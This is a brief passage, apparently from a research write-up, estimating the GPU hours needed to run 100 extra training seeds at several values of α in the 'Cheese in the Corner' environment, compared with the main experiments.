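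Running more seeds at a few values of α would be feasible. Ordinary training in Cheese in the Corner takes about 40 minutes per run on one graphics processor, so 100 runs at each of α = 1%, 3% and 10% would take about 200 hours, compared with about 1,200 hours for the main experiments.
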